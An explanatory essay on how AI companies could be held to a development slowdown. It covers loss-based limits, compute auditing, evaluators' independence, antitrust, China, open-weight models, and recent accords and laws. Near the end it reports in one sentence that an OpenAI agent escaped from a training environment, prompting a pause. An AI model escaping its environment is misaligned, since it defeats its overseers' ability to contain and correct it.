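Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to guess. The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic appear closer to any limit than it is. For example, if a word has a total loss of 1.4, the average loss per token is 0.7 when the word is split into two tokens and 0.47 when it is split into three. Measuring loss per character would remove most of the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly said they were open to such adjustments.

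Zach Stein-Perlman replied to that post with a more basic criticism, that a limit on finished models does not stop a company from discovering better training methods. Capabilities could then jump when the limit lifts or somebody steals the methods. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use to improve AI.

### Who would check?

To enforce a cap on computing power, inspectors would have to see how companies use their data centres. A data centre is as hard to hide as a uranium plant, but from outside it looks the same whether it is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. The Acheson–Lilienthal report tried to avoid this problem in its plan for controlling atomic energy.

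Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, with its purpose, and publish the totals after an audit. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. Under pacing, that falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent serves customers. They concede that companies could cheat the basic version. They estimate that further safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors, but nobody has tried this on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

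Auditors would also need to know which jobs count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest and hardest to evade. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety and for serving the public. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting harmless research does less damage than leaving a loophole. This would restrict some alignment research, because much of it resembles work that makes models more capable.

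Amodei's embedded evaluators could examine such records, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf argues that the comparison fails because bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the companies or their investors pay them well, they will depend on the people they are checking, but if they earn a fifth of what the company staff beside them earn, they will soon apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects their relationship with the companies to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

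Karpf also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small, is not really independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. These are strong reasons not to rely on evaluators as the only check, but weaker reasons to dismiss them as a source of information, because evaluators who can't stop a company can still tell the public what it is doing if their contract allows it. A regulator that chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the industry would remove much of the conflict of interest. That would take a law, and Anthropic has called for one that would make testing compulsory and let the government block unsafe models.

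### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

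Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. According to the Associated Press, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will probably need more than public statements, because calling for a slowdown is different from agreeing to one, and American law protects companies that lobby openly for regulation. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details of a slowdown.

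Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could instead adopt the same public limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. This is legally safer than a private deal, though a court could still ask whether the companies had coordinated. A limit set by law would be safer still, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

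David Sacks was right that AI companies need nobody's permission to slow down, since antitrust rules restrict agreements and any company may take longer over its own models. Karpf similarly observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Whether a company would slow down alone or delay a share sale is a fair test of how much it will give up. But slowing down alone is a weak alternative to an agreement, because in most models of the race one firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

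### China and open models

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claims that China will not pause. He may well be right if the United States pauses alone, but China might still accept an agreement in which both countries slowed down.

A limited slowdown might not need China's participation at first. If American companies are several months ahead, they could use some of that time to work on safety and still be in front. Amodei thinks they could pace development without giving up their lead, and Anthropic wants the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would help preserve it. But the United States would then be securing its advantage before negotiating, and asking China to accept limits while it was behind. Gromyko objected to a similar sequence. An offer that required the United States to give something up early on would be a better test of Bessent's claim.

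Verification is also harder between governments than between companies. Anthropic can invite in an outside evaluator such as METR, but neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read the logs of a military data centre. The two governments might start with something less intrusive, such as telling each other about serious incidents.

Open-weight models weaken any agreement. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. Axios reports that these models are closing the gap with the best American ones. Training open models also requires large data centres, so a cap on computing power could cover their developers during training, but it could not cover the people who adapt a model after its release. An agreement could therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities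 but not reverse it.

A rule against releasing weights would close part of that gap, but it would also help companies that sell access to closed models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, but published weights are hard to take back whether or not Anthropic gains from the rule. A rule that applied the same limit to open and closed models would be harder to dismiss as protection for one company.

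### What binds the companies now

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews are also due that month.

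The companies face no penalty for missing these dates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, and the deadlines do not limit how fast they may advance. The accord could still become the basis for a limit. Altman has suggested that the standards it calls for could include perplexity, and the White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

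Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects some employees who report dangers. But the law sets no limit on capabilities, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford such a fine.

The federal government has shown it can do more. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan reports that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. These orders delayed access to finished models and did not stop either company from training the next one, but they weaken the claim that governments cannot restrain the industry.

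Two bans proposed by members of Congress would go much further, though neither is law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, which the magazine Reason objects would criminalise AI already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrow ban would be easier to defend, but someone would still have to decide how much help from AI makes ordinary research count as self-improvement.

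### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI has paused at least twice, first for two weeks after the July incident. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

Both interruptions were real, but they were responses to particular failures, and OpenAI resumed work after each. In late August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It released Astra in early September and had released GPT-6.2 by late November. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for an immediate slowdown, introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that same month. Releasing a model is compatible with pacing if the company has slowed the work behind it, but neither company has published figures showing that it has.

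By contrast, OpenAI's perplexity scores show progress speeding up about sevenfold from February 2026, but they are not conclusive. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may explain the curve's shape, and OpenAI admits that its test uses a small amount of text. Companies also train models for months before releasing them, so most of the models on the curve reflect decisions made before anyone promised to slow down. Models that start training after September 2026 will be a fairer test, if OpenAI and Anthropic keep publishing their scores.
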